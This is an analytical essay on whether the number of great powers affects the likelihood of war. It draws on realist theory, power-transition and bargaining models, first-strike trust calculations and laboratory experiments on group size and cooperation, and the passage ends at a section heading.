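An older argument for multipolarity relies on how states choose their allies. Haas credits Morton Kaplan, an American political scientist, with putting the views of the classical balance-of-power writers into systematic form. In *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), Kaplan described a balance-of-power system as one whose main states follow six rules:

1. Increase your capabilities, but negotiate rather than fight.
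2. Fight rather than miss a chance to increase your capabilities.
3. Stop fighting rather than eliminate a main state.
4. Oppose any state or coalition that threatens to dominate the system.
5. Restrain states that want to subject the others to a supranational authority.
6. Let defeated main states return as acceptable partners, or bring a lesser state up to take the place of one that is lost.

The third and sixth rules make sense because alignments can change. A state may later need its current enemy's help against an aggressor, so destroying that enemy would be wasteful. After Napoleon's defeat, the victors left France a great power and admitted it to their councils in 1818. In 1866 Bismarck stopped the war against Austria after one decisive victory, and Prussia took no Austrian territory for itself. Kaplan thought such a system needed at least five main states. With only three, the defeat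 of one leaves two victors and no other main state to restrain the stronger.

Under the second of these rules, states should fight when they can gain by it, so there could be many wars even if every state obeyed all the rules. The wars would be limited, and the system would be stable only in the sense that no main state would disappear.

It is also unclear why states would obey Kaplan's rules. The first two follow from self-interest, but the fourth tempts states to leave the balancing to others (buck-passing), and a state strong enough to dominate has little reason to obey the third. The rules describe what would preserve the system, but Kaplan still needs to show that each state gains by obeying them.

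### Uncertainty and caution

The classical realist Hans Morgenthau made part of that argument in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). When allies are unreliable and any state may join either side, no government can be sure how strong its opponents will be. Morgenthau thought this uncertainty made rulers cautious. That caution disappears when only two powers remain and all other states have chosen sides.

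The crisis of 1875 shows how third powers can restrain a state that threatens war. German newspapers hinted at a preventive war against France, which was recovering quickly from its defeat in 1871. Britain and Russia, neither allied to France, objected, and Bismarck backed down. He may never have intended to attack, so the case is better evidence that third powers can force a retreat than that they prevented a war.

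Waltz and Mearsheimer expect the same flexibility to tempt aggressors. Whether it does depends on how likely a potential attacker thinks intervention is, and on what it stands to gain or lose. Suppose that it gains *G* if other powers stay out and loses *L* if they intervene, and that it puts the probability of intervention at *q*. It expects to gain from attacking when (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*, that is, when *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is four times *G*, the attacker holds back as long as it thinks the chance of intervention is above one in five, so it can be deterred even when it is very unsure whether other powers will intervene.

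Whether uncertainty helps depends on what it replaces. A weak state that had no possible protector becomes safer when an attacker must consider that someone might intervene. But if a superpower is certain to resist, *q* is already close to one, and doubt can only make an attack more tempting. Morgenthau's argument is therefore weakest when multipolarity is compared with the kind of bipolar system Waltz describes. The argument also requires attackers to estimate *q* realistically, because a ruler who badly underestimates it will not be cautious.

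### Why multipolar systems may not last

Deutsch and Singer concluded that multipolar systems destroy themselves in the long run, even when their members follow balance-of-power policies. If states sometimes disappear and new ones rarely replace them, the number of states shrinks over time. They cited Arnold Toynbee's account of the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 in 1527, an average loss of one every three or four years.

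They still judged tight bipolar systems to be substantially less stable in both the short and long run. They hoped that if governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, the shift from the bipolar world of the early 1950s to a more multipolar one in the 1960s might give humanity time to find a more dependable basis for world order.

The number of great powers need not decline, because new ones can arise, as Italy, Japan and the United States did after 1815. Kaplan's sixth rule calls for such replacements. But the possibility of decline still weakens the case for multipolarity over long periods. Each power lost would bring the system closer to the bipolar arrangement that Deutsch and Singer considered most dangerous, and some of the losses would probably come through war.

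## The view that the number of powers is not decisive

Waltz reached the opposite conclusion from Deutsch and Singer, but all three treated the number of great powers as the main thing to study. Many scholars doubt that it is. Europe was multipolar from 1648 to 1914 but went through both decades of frequent war and decades of peace, so multipolarity alone cannot explain the difference. Wohlforth (2014), in *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited*, notes that most scholars gave up long ago on finding a simple causal link between the distribution of power and war. Some scholars instead study how far ahead the strongest state is or whether it is declining, while others study how easy conquest is, what nuclear weapons have changed, or whether states' possessions match their strength.

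### A clear leader

Power-transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958), holds that the danger of war comes when a second state catches up with the strongest one. The second state can then challenge an order that the leader set up and that mainly benefits the leader. When the gap is wide, the stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, and the weaker one would be foolish to fight. Defenders of the balance of power usually argue the opposite, that states of about equal strength restrain one another. Organski's theory concerns the gap between the two strongest states, and the number of other great powers has little role in it.

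In *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin (1988) traces the idea to Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In a stable system, every state knows who leads. Then one state grows faster than the rest, as Athens did through trade, sea power and empire. It comes into conflict with the leader, other states choose sides, and a small incident can start a war that decides who will lead next. In this account, the division into two hostile blocs is a late symptom of the shift in power, whereas Wayman treats it as a separate property of a system.

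Gilpin limits the theory to wars over the leadership of the whole system. Gilpin thinks most wars come from distrust and escalation and have little to do with the system's structure. In the theory, an unstable hierarchy is a necessary but not sufficient cause even of wars over leadership.

The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. But the list includes only rivalries that had already become threatening, so it cannot show how often a rising state leads to such a rivalry.

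### A single superpower

If a wide gap in power keeps the peace, a world with only one great power should be the safest. Wohlforth (1999) made this case for the period after the Cold War in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*. He argued that no state could hope to beat the United States in a war or a long rivalry, so none had reason to try. The United States could also calm quarrels between other major states, since whichever side it backed would almost certainly win. He saw US withdrawal from international affairs as the main threat to this arrangement.

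Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but argues that other kinds of war become more likely. With two or more great powers, a small state in trouble with one can often find protection from another. Under unipolarity it has nobody to turn to. It also cannot be sure how long the superpower will accept the status quo, so it may arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the superpower may attack to prevent this. Small states will also resist a superpower that tries to change the status quo in its favour. If the superpower withdraws, other states may fight among themselves. Monteiro therefore thinks each of the superpower's main strategies can lead to war.

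Monteiro supports the argument with Correlates of War data. A "great-power year" is one great power for one year, so five great powers produce fifty great-power years in a decade. All the figures in the table come from Monteiro's counts, but the last column is the number of wars divided by the number of calendar years.

| Period | Share of great-power years spent at war | Wars involving a great power | Wars per 100 great-power years | Wars per 100 calendar years |
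|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, multipolar | 18% | 33 | 4.2 | 25 |
| 1946–1989, bipolar | 16% | 3 | 3.4 | 7 |
| 1990–2011, unipolar | 59% | 4 | 18.2 | 18 |

Monteiro calls unipolarity the most conflict-prone system on the basis of the second and fourth columns, which measure how warlike the average great power was. When the United States is the only great power, any war it fights means that every great power is at war. The last column measures how often a new war involving a great power began, and the multipolar period was the worst by that measure. Bipolarity does best on every measure, but one period had only three wars and another only four, so one more or one fewer would change the rates considerably.

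In a review of the article, Wohlforth (2012) accepted two of Monteiro's criticisms, that peace among the major states depends on the United States choosing to stay involved and that the original argument included no definite claim about wars with or between minor powers. But Wohlforth called Monteiro's measure a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". More than 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents in those two countries after the original governments had fallen, and a theory about relations between states does not obviously explain that. Wohlforth considered the period after 1990 the most peaceful since the modern state system began, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths or an individual's risk of dying in a war.

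The two mostly address different questions. Monteiro's figures are good evidence that being the only superpower did not keep the United States out of wars, but poor evidence that the world as a whole became more violent.

### How many great powers are there now?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 started a large war between a major power and a weaker neighbour. Wohlforth had conceded in 1999, in a passage Monteiro quotes, that the case for a peaceful unipolar world is weaker for such conflicts if the superpower has no close ties to the weaker state. The invasion is evidence about unipolarity only if the world was still unipolar in 2022, and scholars disagree about whether it was.

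Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar and was not about to become either. Lind's *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) counts two great powers. It finds that China is a superpower by most measures, that Russia and India are not great powers, and that a state can be a dangerous rival to the leader long before it is equally strong. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* counts three, adding Russia, as Mearsheimer does. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) describes the emerging system as "unbalanced multipolarity", in which the United States and China are ahead but power is spreading to several capable middle-sized states.

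The invasion of Ukraine took place under unipolarity, bipolarity or multipolarity, depending on how the powers are counted. Forecasts also depend on the count. Someone who accepts both Waltz's theory and Lind's count should expect relative safety. Under Motin's count, the same states form what Motin considers the most warlike system.

Much of the disagreement is about how to measure power. Some studies call a system unipolar if one state holds half of all power resources, bipolar if two states together do, and multipolar if it takes three or more. The most common index, from the Correlates of War project, includes population and steel production, which mattered more for the armies of 1940 than they do today. National income measures what a state could build given time. In 1939 the United States had the nineteenth-largest military in the world, and five years later it had by far the strongest.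 But income is also misleading, since Qatar is rich but too small ever to field a large army. The political scientist Michael Beckley multiplies national income by income per person, because a large population has to be fed and housed as well as armed. If two countries have equal national incomes but one has four times as many people, the more populous one scores a quarter as high.

Studies disagree about polarity even in hindsight. The Stimson Center notes that three studies classify the system of 1919 as unipolar, balanced multipolar and unbalanced multipolar, respectively. Brooks and Wohlforth (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century*, argue that polarity is useful for comparing different kinds of system but not for following changes within a system. China could grow for decades without changing the number of great powers, and the number would then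 change as soon as someone decided that China qualified as one.

### Fear of decline

Dale Copeland makes a similar criticism of Waltz in *The Origins of Major War*. He argues that changes in relative strength can explain why a system at peace in one decade is at war in the next, but the number of powers cannot, because it usually stays the same for long periods.

Copeland also sees a gap in the theories of Organski and Gilpin. A rising state has little reason to attack, because if it waits it will be stronger and can win more and lose less. A state that expects to be weaker later does have a reason to fight now. Copeland therefore predicts that a dominant but declining military power will usually be the one to start a major war, especially if its leaders think the decline will be steep and they cannot stop it. According to Copeland, German leaders in both world wars chose war only after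 they saw Germany declining, and declining powers also brought on the seven earlier major wars in the study.

Gilpin's version of Thucydides is closer to this view than the criticism suggests. In it, the Spartans, alarmed by the growth of Athens, delivered the ultimatum that led to war. When one state rises, another declines relative to it, so a list of rivalries between rising and ruling powers can support either theory unless it also records who started each war and why.

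Copeland argues that the number of great powers still affects when a declining state will start a major war. In a multipolar system, the state needs marked military superiority before it will risk one, because it may have to fight several others. In a bipolar system it has only one equal to defeat, so it may attack when the two are roughly level, and sometimes even when it is weaker. Copeland cites wars between the two roughly equal great powers in three bipolar systems: Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century. If these cases are sound, two equal powers are not especially safe, but the cases are few and all predate the industrial age.

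This theory has trouble explaining the end of the Cold War. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was one of two great powers and was falling behind, yet it gave up its empire in eastern Europe instead of fighting. Nuclear weapons may explain why it did not attack, but not why it gave up so much. Lebow (1994), in *The long peace, the end of the cold war, and the failure of realism*, argues that realists accounted for the Soviet retreat only after it had happened. Lebow also concludes, more broadly, that the structure of the system does not determine what states do. The democratic industrial countries have formed a community whose members no longer prepare for war with one another, partly because they feared what anarchy would otherwise bring.

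### How easy conquest is

Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, tested Waltz's claim on Europe between 1495 and 1559. Waltz had relied on only three cases, the multipolar systems before each world war and the bipolar Cold War, and had not ruled out other explanations for the differences between them. In Hopf's period, the number of great powers fell from several to two, a change he dates to 1521. If the number of powers were decisive, war should then have become rarer, but it remained about as common as before.

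Hopf argues that this was because the offence-defence balance (how easy it is to attack compared with defending) had not changed either. Hopf's definition of the balance includes military technology, leaders' beliefs about strategy, and whether conquered land gives the conqueror resources for further conquests. Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* also finds that war is more likely when conquest is easy, and lists ten ways that easy conquest can cause war.

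The evidence is mixed. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) inferred the balance from how wars were fought. Long wars of attrition between equal armies suggest that defence was stronger, and short wars with decisive battles suggest that offence was. By this test, defence was stronger from 1648 to 1789, when wars were frequent and bloody, and offence was stronger from 1815 to 1914, when wars were fewer and less destructive. Hopf and Van Evera would expect the reverse. Fearon's explanation is that a ruler who starts a war when defence is strong risks little more than a border province, but may lose the throne when armies can march on the capital.

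Fearon also shows how easily the idea becomes circular. Let *A* be what a state expects to get from attacking, and *D* what it expects if the other side attacks and it defends. The balance shifts towards offence when *A* − *D* rises. Germany's victory with tanks in 1940 does not by itself show that tanks favoured attack. Germany had learned to use them before its enemies had, which changed the balance of power, so it might have done just as well on the defensive. In earlier work Van Evera had counted states' readiness to help victims of aggression as part of the defence's advantage. Fearon objects that this comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to prevent it.

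Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states fare worst when offence has a moderate advantage. They must arm heavily to deter attack, and the wars that occur are long and destructive. When offence has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short. The balance between offence and defence may therefore affect the damage wars do differently from how often they occur.

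### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology that favours peace by making attack hopeless. A state has a secure second-strike force if enough of its weapons would survive any surprise attack to destroy the attacker. If two states both have such forces, neither can win a war against the other, whatever their relative strength and however many other powers there are. Fearon notes that how states deploy the weapons also matters. An enemy has much more reason to strike first against bombers crowded onto a few exposed airfields than against missiles it cannot find.

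Bipolarity and nuclear weapons coincided during the Cold War, so the years after it are more useful for separating their effects. Bipolarity ended in 1991, but the weapons remained, and no two great powers have fought since. This fits both the nuclear explanation and Wohlforth's. Mearsheimer's prediction of a more violent Europe is not a clean test either, because he assumed that the superpowers would withdraw, but American troops stayed.

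Monteiro's account of unipolarity offers some further support. It divides states other than the superpower into major powers, which can deter it, and minor powers, which cannot. All nuclear-armed states count as major powers. The United States fought four wars between 1990 and 2011, all against governments without nuclear weapons.

John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace, because the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' satisfaction with its results were enough to discourage another world war. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent all fighting. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested them.

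### Powell's model: strength and possessions

Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) offers a possible answer, proposed by neither side, to the dispute over whether equality or inequality of power is safer. As Organski argued, when one state grows stronger, its weaker neighbour becomes more willing to accept any given demand. But the stronger state will also demand more, and the neighbour may refuse. To weigh these two effects, Powell built a game in which two states bargain over territory and either can go to war.

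State A holds a share *q* of the territory and state B holds the rest. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. A loses an amount *c* by fighting, whatever the outcome, so it can expect *p* − *c* from war. It prefers war to the status quo only if *p* − *c* is greater than *q*, in which case Powell calls it dissatisfied. The two states cannot both be dissatisfied, because what they expect from war would then have to add up to more than the whole territory, and fighting can only reduce the total.

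If B knew A's cost of fighting, it would offer A a share of *p* − *c*, just enough that A would gain nothing by fighting, and there would be no war. But B has to guess that cost. A larger offer makes war less likely but may give A more than it would have settled for, so B often makes an offer that carries some risk of war.

Powell works out the case in which each state thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, where 1 is the value of the whole territory. If B offers a share *x*, between *q* and *p*, A attacks whenever its cost is below *p* − *x*, so the probability of war is *p* − *x*. Powell then finds B's best offer and averages over B's own possible costs. Let *d* be the absolute difference between *p* and *q*. The probability of war is *d* − *d*² when *d* is at most one half, and one quarter when *d* is larger. It stops rising because B then offers correspondingly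 more as the mismatch grows. The table applies the formula to three divisions of territory.

| A's chance of winning a war | A holds 50% | A holds 70% | A holds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 24% |
| 70% | 16% | 0 | 16% |
| 90% | 24% | 16% | 0 |

War is least likely when each state's share of the territory matches what it could expect to win by force. Equal strength is therefore safest only when the two states also hold equal shares. If A holds 90 per cent of the territory, equal strength is the most dangerous case in the table, and a large advantage for A is the safest.

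Powell's exact percentages depend on his assumptions about costs, but his main result holds under other cost assumptions as long as neither state is risk-seeking. The result does depend on how the states bargain. In a model by James Fearon, one state seizes something and the other must accept the loss or fight, and the probability of war is the same whatever the balance of strength.

Powell's result helps explain power transitions. When a state grows, its chance of winning a war rises at once, but its borders and privileges date from an earlier time and no longer match its strength. The result also suggests that statistical studies of equality and war contradict one another because they measured strength but not satisfaction with the status quo. Satisfaction is hard to measure, and Powell had no good way to do it. His model also holds relative strength fixed, so it leaves out the fear of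 decline that Copeland considers the main motive for major war.

### How a third power changes the gap

Powell calls the restriction to two states the model's most significant limitation, and later extended the work to a third state that chooses a side (1999). Relative strength alone determines *p* when there are only two states, but adding a third makes *p* also depend on what that state does.

Suppose A has 40 units of strength, B and C have 30 each, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the strength in the fight. Against B alone, A wins with probability 40/70, or 57 per cent. If A already holds 57 per cent of what the two dispute, neither has a reason to fight. C's support can change this without changing the gap in strength between A and B. If C is known to support B, A's chance falls to 40 per cent, B becomes the dissatisfied state, and Powell's formula gives a 14 per cent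 probability of war. If C supports A instead, A's chance rises to 70 per cent and the probability of war is 11 per cent. If A had held only 40 per cent to begin with, C's support for B would have removed the danger of war.

Power-transition theorists faced this problem with the world wars. Germany had clearly overtaken Britain by 1913, so under the original theory the dangerous moment had passed. Organski and Jacek Kugler found that the wars began after Germany had overtaken Britain but before Germany's coalition had overtaken Britain's. Copeland points out that comparing coalitions gives up much of the original claim that the two strongest states are what matters.

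The example also assumes that everyone knows what C will do. Suppose A expects C to stay out, while B expects C's help. A then puts its chance of winning at 57 per cent, and B puts its chance at 60 per cent. Together they expect 117 per cent of the territory, and if both expect only small losses from a war, no division can satisfy them. Two states on their own can also misjudge each other's armies, but here A and B know exactly how strong all three states are and disagree only about what C will do.

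## Is restraint harder to keep among three than between two?

A simpler game isolates doubt about what other states will do by giving all states equal strength and nothing to bargain over. It extends the first-strike game from two players to any number.

### A game that ends with the first attack

In every period, each of *n* states either attacks or holds off, without knowing what the others are choosing. If all hold off, each gets 3, and another period follows with probability *d*. If any state attacks, the game ends after that period's payoffs. A lone attacker gets 4, two or more attackers get 2 each, and any state that held off gets 1.

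Peace for as long as the game lasts is worth *V* = 3/(1 − *d*) on average, where *d* is the chance of another round. When *d* is 0.5, *V* is 6. A state that is sure all the others will hold off gets *V* by holding off too, or 4 by attacking now. Peace is therefore an equilibrium when *V* is at least 4, which requires *d* to be at least 1/4. This condition doesn't depend on the number of states, so ten states that are sure of one another can keep the peace as easily as two. In the earlier version of the game, *d* had to be at least 1/2, because an attacker still collected 2 in every later round, whereas here it gets nothing after the attack.

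Mutual attack is also an equilibrium for any *n* and *d*. A state that expects an attack gets 2 by attacking and only 1 by holding off. Since both peace and war are equilibria, the theory so far does not predict which will occur. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) surveyed experiments on the two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that people often fail to cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. Cooperation was common only where it was the better choice even for players with serious doubts about their partners, which economists call strategic uncertainty.

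### The trust that restraint requires

In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) extended the standard measure of these doubts from two players to any number. The same method works for the first-strike game. Suppose each state either attacks in the first period or never attacks, and thinks each of the others is peaceful with probability *q*, independently of the rest. If the first period passes without an attack, all the states must be peaceful, and peace is certain from then on.

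The probability that all *n* − 1 other states are peaceful is *Q* = *q*ⁿ⁻¹. A state that holds off gets *V* with probability *Q* and 1 otherwise. A state that attacks gets 4 with probability *Q* and 2 otherwise. Holding off is at least as good when

*QV* + (1 − *Q*) ≥ 4*Q* + 2(1 − *Q*),

which simplifies to

*q*ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 1/(*V* − 3).

The table gives the lowest *q* that satisfies this condition, meaning the trust a state needs in each of the others.

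| States | *d* = 0.3 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

When *d* is 0.5, a state with one rival should hold off even if it thinks the rival is nearly twice as likely to attack as not. With two rivals, it should hold off only if it thinks each is more likely than not to hold off too. Adding the third state raises the trust required in each rival by 0.24, more than adding the fourth and fifth combined. A longer future can offset this increase. If *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, three states need only as much trust as two did at 0.5.

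In this game, adding a rival can lead a state to attack even if nobody misjudges anything. A state whose trust in each rival is moderate and accurate may be right to hold off when it has one rival and to attack when it has two. Waltz and Mearsheimer, by contrast, argued that more powers mean more misjudgement.

The result also holds when states prefer mutual peace to attacking alone. In a single round of the stag hunt, with 4 for peace and 3 for attacking alone, a state needs a trust level *q* of 0.5 with one rival and 0.71 with two. The trust required in the repeated game depends on the assumption that peace lasts if no one attacks in the first period. If each rival instead has the same chance of attacking in every period, the trust required at *d* = 0.5 rises to 0.62 with one rival and 0.79 with two.

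Whether rivals act independently matters more. If a state believes that its rivals will either all hold off or all attack, a second rival adds no new doubt, and the required trust stays at 0.33 however many states there are. States might well act alike, for example if the same crisis alarms all of them. Vespa and colleagues designed their experiment to test this as an alternative hypothesis.

### More states that might attack

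More players also make war more likely for a reason unrelated to trust. If each state independently attacks with probability *p*, however many states there are, the probability that at least one attacks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of states. With *p* at 10 per cent, that is 19 per cent for two states, 27 per cent for three and 41 per cent for five.

Going from two states to three raises the number of possible attackers by half, so a small risk of war also rises by about half. Counting pairs would imply a larger increase, because the number of pairs triples.

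The two effects can occur together. Suppose a third state joins and the loss of trust raises each state's chance of attacking from 10 to 20 per cent. The probability of war then rises by 30 points, from 19 to 49 per cent. Without the loss of trust, the extra state would have raised it by only 8 points. To separate the effects, we need to know how often each player attacked as well as how many games ended in war. The same problem arises with Chupilkin's language-model version of this game, in which war broke out in 65 per cent of games with two agents and 81.3 per cent with three.

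### Repeated dilemmas with human players

The human experiments closest to this game have only two players. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two people earn money over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other, who then loses all earnings so far and can no longer strike back. Players did not attack out of pure spite, but they strongly feared that others would, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), a later first-strike experiment, also used pairs. Evidence on larger groups comes from other games with a similar conflict between restraint and temptation.

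Vespa and colleagues had 252 students play repeated dilemmas in groups of two, four or ten. Each student played 20 games with changing partners, and after every round there was a 3/4 chance of another. Each player earned \$20 if everyone cooperated and \$11 if everyone defected. In the high-temptation version, a player who defected while all the others cooperated earned \$29, and a player who cooperated while anyone else defected earned \$2. In the low-temptation version, these amounts were \$21 and \$10. A single defector spoiled cooperation for the whole group, much as one attack ends the first-strike game. The table gives results from the last five games, when the players were experienced.

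| Players | Gain from defecting | Trust needed in each other player | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | \$9 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | \$9 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | \$1 | 0.33 | 79% | 41% |
| 10 | \$1 | 0.69 | 36% | 18% |

With the same payoffs, increasing the number of players from two to four almost eliminated cooperation. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that people expect all the others to act alike, since group size should then have made no difference. The trust threshold predicts later cooperation fairly well. Pairs with a high temptation and groups of four with a low one have the same threshold, and they ended up with similar levels of cooperation. The threshold is less accurate for the first round, when people responded more to the size of the temptation than it implies.

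The same data show the arithmetic effect. In the first round, people in the low-temptation groups of four were much more likely to cooperate than people in pairs. But if each of a person's three partners cooperates with probability 0.79, all three cooperate only about half the time, which is no more often than the one partner in a pair did.

Vespa and colleagues then let players exchange free-form messages before a game. At payoffs where later cooperation had been below 1 per cent, it rose to 80 per cent, and first-round cooperation reached 95 per cent. The messages were not binding, so the earlier failure was largely due to doubt about what others would do. Messages no longer helped when the experimenters made the expected length of the game so short that cooperation was barely an equilibrium.

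*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) compared groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment in games that lasted a minute on average. Payoffs depended on the share of the others who cooperated, so one defector did less harm in a large group. The condition for cooperation to be an equilibrium was also the same for every group size. Average cooperation still fell steadily, from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine.

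Groups of three did better than this trend suggests. In the longer games, their cooperation dropped at first and then recovered to about the level of pairs. They also learned faster, with cooperation rising by 45 percentage points between the first seven games and the last seven, compared with 29 in pairs. Groups of four or more showed no such improvement and hardly ever reached full cooperation.

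States probably could not learn in the same way. The groups of three recovered after some members defected, and they had 21 games to gain experience. In the first-strike game, a single attack ends the game, so if three players need experience to become as restrained as two, they have little chance to gain it.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also found conditions in which group size mattered less. When they increased the gain from defecting against cooperators, group size no longer had a significant effect, partly because even pairs found it harder to cooperate. In another version, players could choose any degree of cooperation. Cooperation then fell sharply in the smaller groups, even though players could have built trust in small steps. Groups of nine had cooperated little to begin with, so the effect of group size disappeared under the basic payoffs. States can usually choose among many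 degrees of hostility, so an experiment that offers only peace or attack may exaggerate how much the number of states matters.

### When larger groups cooperate more

In some dilemmas, larger groups cooperate more. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) reports two games played by people recruited online in the United States. In a prisoner's dilemma with a benefit of \$0.30 and a cost of \$0.10 for both group sizes, 75 people played in pairs and 78 in groups of eleven. Fewer people cooperated in the larger groups. In a public-goods game, where people decide how much to pay into a common fund that gives every member a return, 62 people played in small groups and 66 in large ones. More people contributed in the large groups.

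The payoffs explain much of the contrast. The public-goods game kept each member's return on a contribution fixed, so in a larger group each contribution benefited more people and full cooperation was worth more to everyone. Other public-goods experiments have had mixed results. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite one with 1,110 participants, in which contributions rose with group size among groups of 10, 40 and 100. In another, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the return was low, but less when it was high.

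In the first-strike game, peace is worth 3 to each state however many states there are, so the prisoner's dilemma is the closer comparison. But a new great power might make peace more valuable to the others, for example by trading with them. If the increase were large enough, restraint could become easier even though each state would have one more rival to worry about.

### Two are few and four are many

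Economists have studied the same question in experimental markets. Firms that sell the same product all earn more if each limits its output, but each can gain by selling more while the others limit theirs. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms limit output without an agreement. It harms customers, but it is a form of mutual restraint among the firms.

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) tested experimental markets with two, three, four and five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent, markets with three firms tended to produce what the Nash equilibrium predicts, and those with four or five never colluded. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier results with two new experiments on 368 people and found less collusion with three firms than with two, and less still with four.

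The effect of going from two actors to three is less certain than the effect of going from two to four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites a study in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three when they could not communicate, but the difference was not statistically significant among participants who were managers. In one experiment that ran for 1,200 periods, firms in markets of two and of three competed hard for the first fifty or so periods and then slowly began to collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the long experiment and confirmed the result for pairs, but none of their groups of four became permanently collusive.

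Communication again removes most of the effect of group size. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) compared markets of two, four and six firms with and without written messages. Two firms colluded more easily than larger groups when they could not exchange messages, but the number of firms made no significant difference when they could. Since great powers talk to one another constantly, experiments without communication may overstate how hard restraint is for them. But firms in these experiments had less to fear from a broken promise than a state that might lose a war.

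### Contests for a prize

Contest experiments are closer to arms races. Each player spends money to try to win a prize, the chance of winning equals the player's share of total spending, and nobody gets their money back. In equilibrium, each of *N* players spends (*N* − 1)*V*/*N*², where *V* is now the value of the prize rather than the value of peace. For a prize of 1,000, that is 250 each with two players, about 188 with four and 99 with nine. Individuals should become less aggressive as the group grows, though total spending should rise slowly towards the value of the prize.

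In *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, Lim, Matros and Turocy (2013) ran this contest with groups of two, four and nine. Spending per person hardly changed with group size, so total spending rose far more than theory predicts, and groups of nine spent almost three times what the prize was worth. When players in small groups changed their spending, they tended to move towards what would earn them more, while players in larger groups were as likely to move away from it.

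Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2021), in *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests*, directly compared groups of two and three players. Each group competed for a prize of 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds. In some sessions the same people stayed together, and in others the computer reshuffled them every round. Group size made no difference to overall spending. But pairs who stayed together spent less than pairs who were reshuffled, while staying together made no difference to spending in groups of three.

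Baik and colleagues had expected this because a third player makes punishments and rewards harder to target. In a pair, a player can punish a high bid by bidding high in the next round and reward a low bid by bidding low. Among three, the same bid affects both opponents, including the one who did nothing to deserve it. Fixed groups, where the third player mattered, are the better comparison for great powers, which face the same few rivals for decades.

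Other contest experiments have found a different effect of group size. In a short review, Sheremeta concludes that laboratory results generally support the theoretical prediction that individuals spend less in larger groups. If so, a third player makes each competitor somewhat more restrained, the opposite of what happens in the repeated dilemmas. These results don't necessarily conflict, because more rivals reduce what extra spending can win in a contest but make it more dangerous to wait in a first-strike game.

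### Targets, allies and unequal strength

An attack in the first-strike game hurts every state that held off and ends the peace for all of them, so the attacker does not choose a target. This fits a general war such as that of 1914 better than the war of 1866, when Prussia fought Austria while Britain, France and Russia stayed out. When an attacker has to choose a target, each of two possible victims may hope that it will choose the other. States can also respond to one rival without affecting the rest, for example by imposing sanctions on it while trading with another. If groups of three fail to keep restraint in the laboratory because players cannot respond to one player at a time, the results overstate how hard restraint is for states.

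The game also leaves out allies, who can raise or lower the trust required. With three states and *d* at 0.5, a state needs a *q* of 0.58. If two states that attacked together could defeat the third and get 3 each instead of 2, the required *q* would rise to 0.69. If instead a victim could count on enough help to get 1.5 rather than 1, it would fall to 0.45.

Finally, the game treats all states as equally strong and equally trustworthy. If a state trusts some rivals more than others, it should hold off only when the product of their separate probabilities of holding off reaches the threshold, which is one third at *d* = 0.5. Suppose A thinks B has an even chance of holding off. If B is its only rival, A should hold off too. If C joins, A should hold off only if it thinks C's chance of holding off is at least two thirds. But if C is too weak to gain anything by attacking, A can be sure that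 C will hold off, and the calculation is the same as with two states. Restraint in this game therefore depends on how many states might strike first, which can be fewer than the number of great powers.

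## Can three states always find a bargain they prefer to war?

In the first-strike game, states can attack or hold off but have nothing to negotiate. Actual rivals usually dispute something they could negotiate, such as a border or the policy of a country that lies between them. Two states can always find terms that both prefer to war if they know enough about each other and can rely on each other's promises. With three states, such terms may not exist even under these conditions, depending on what the states are disputing.

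### Why two states can always settle

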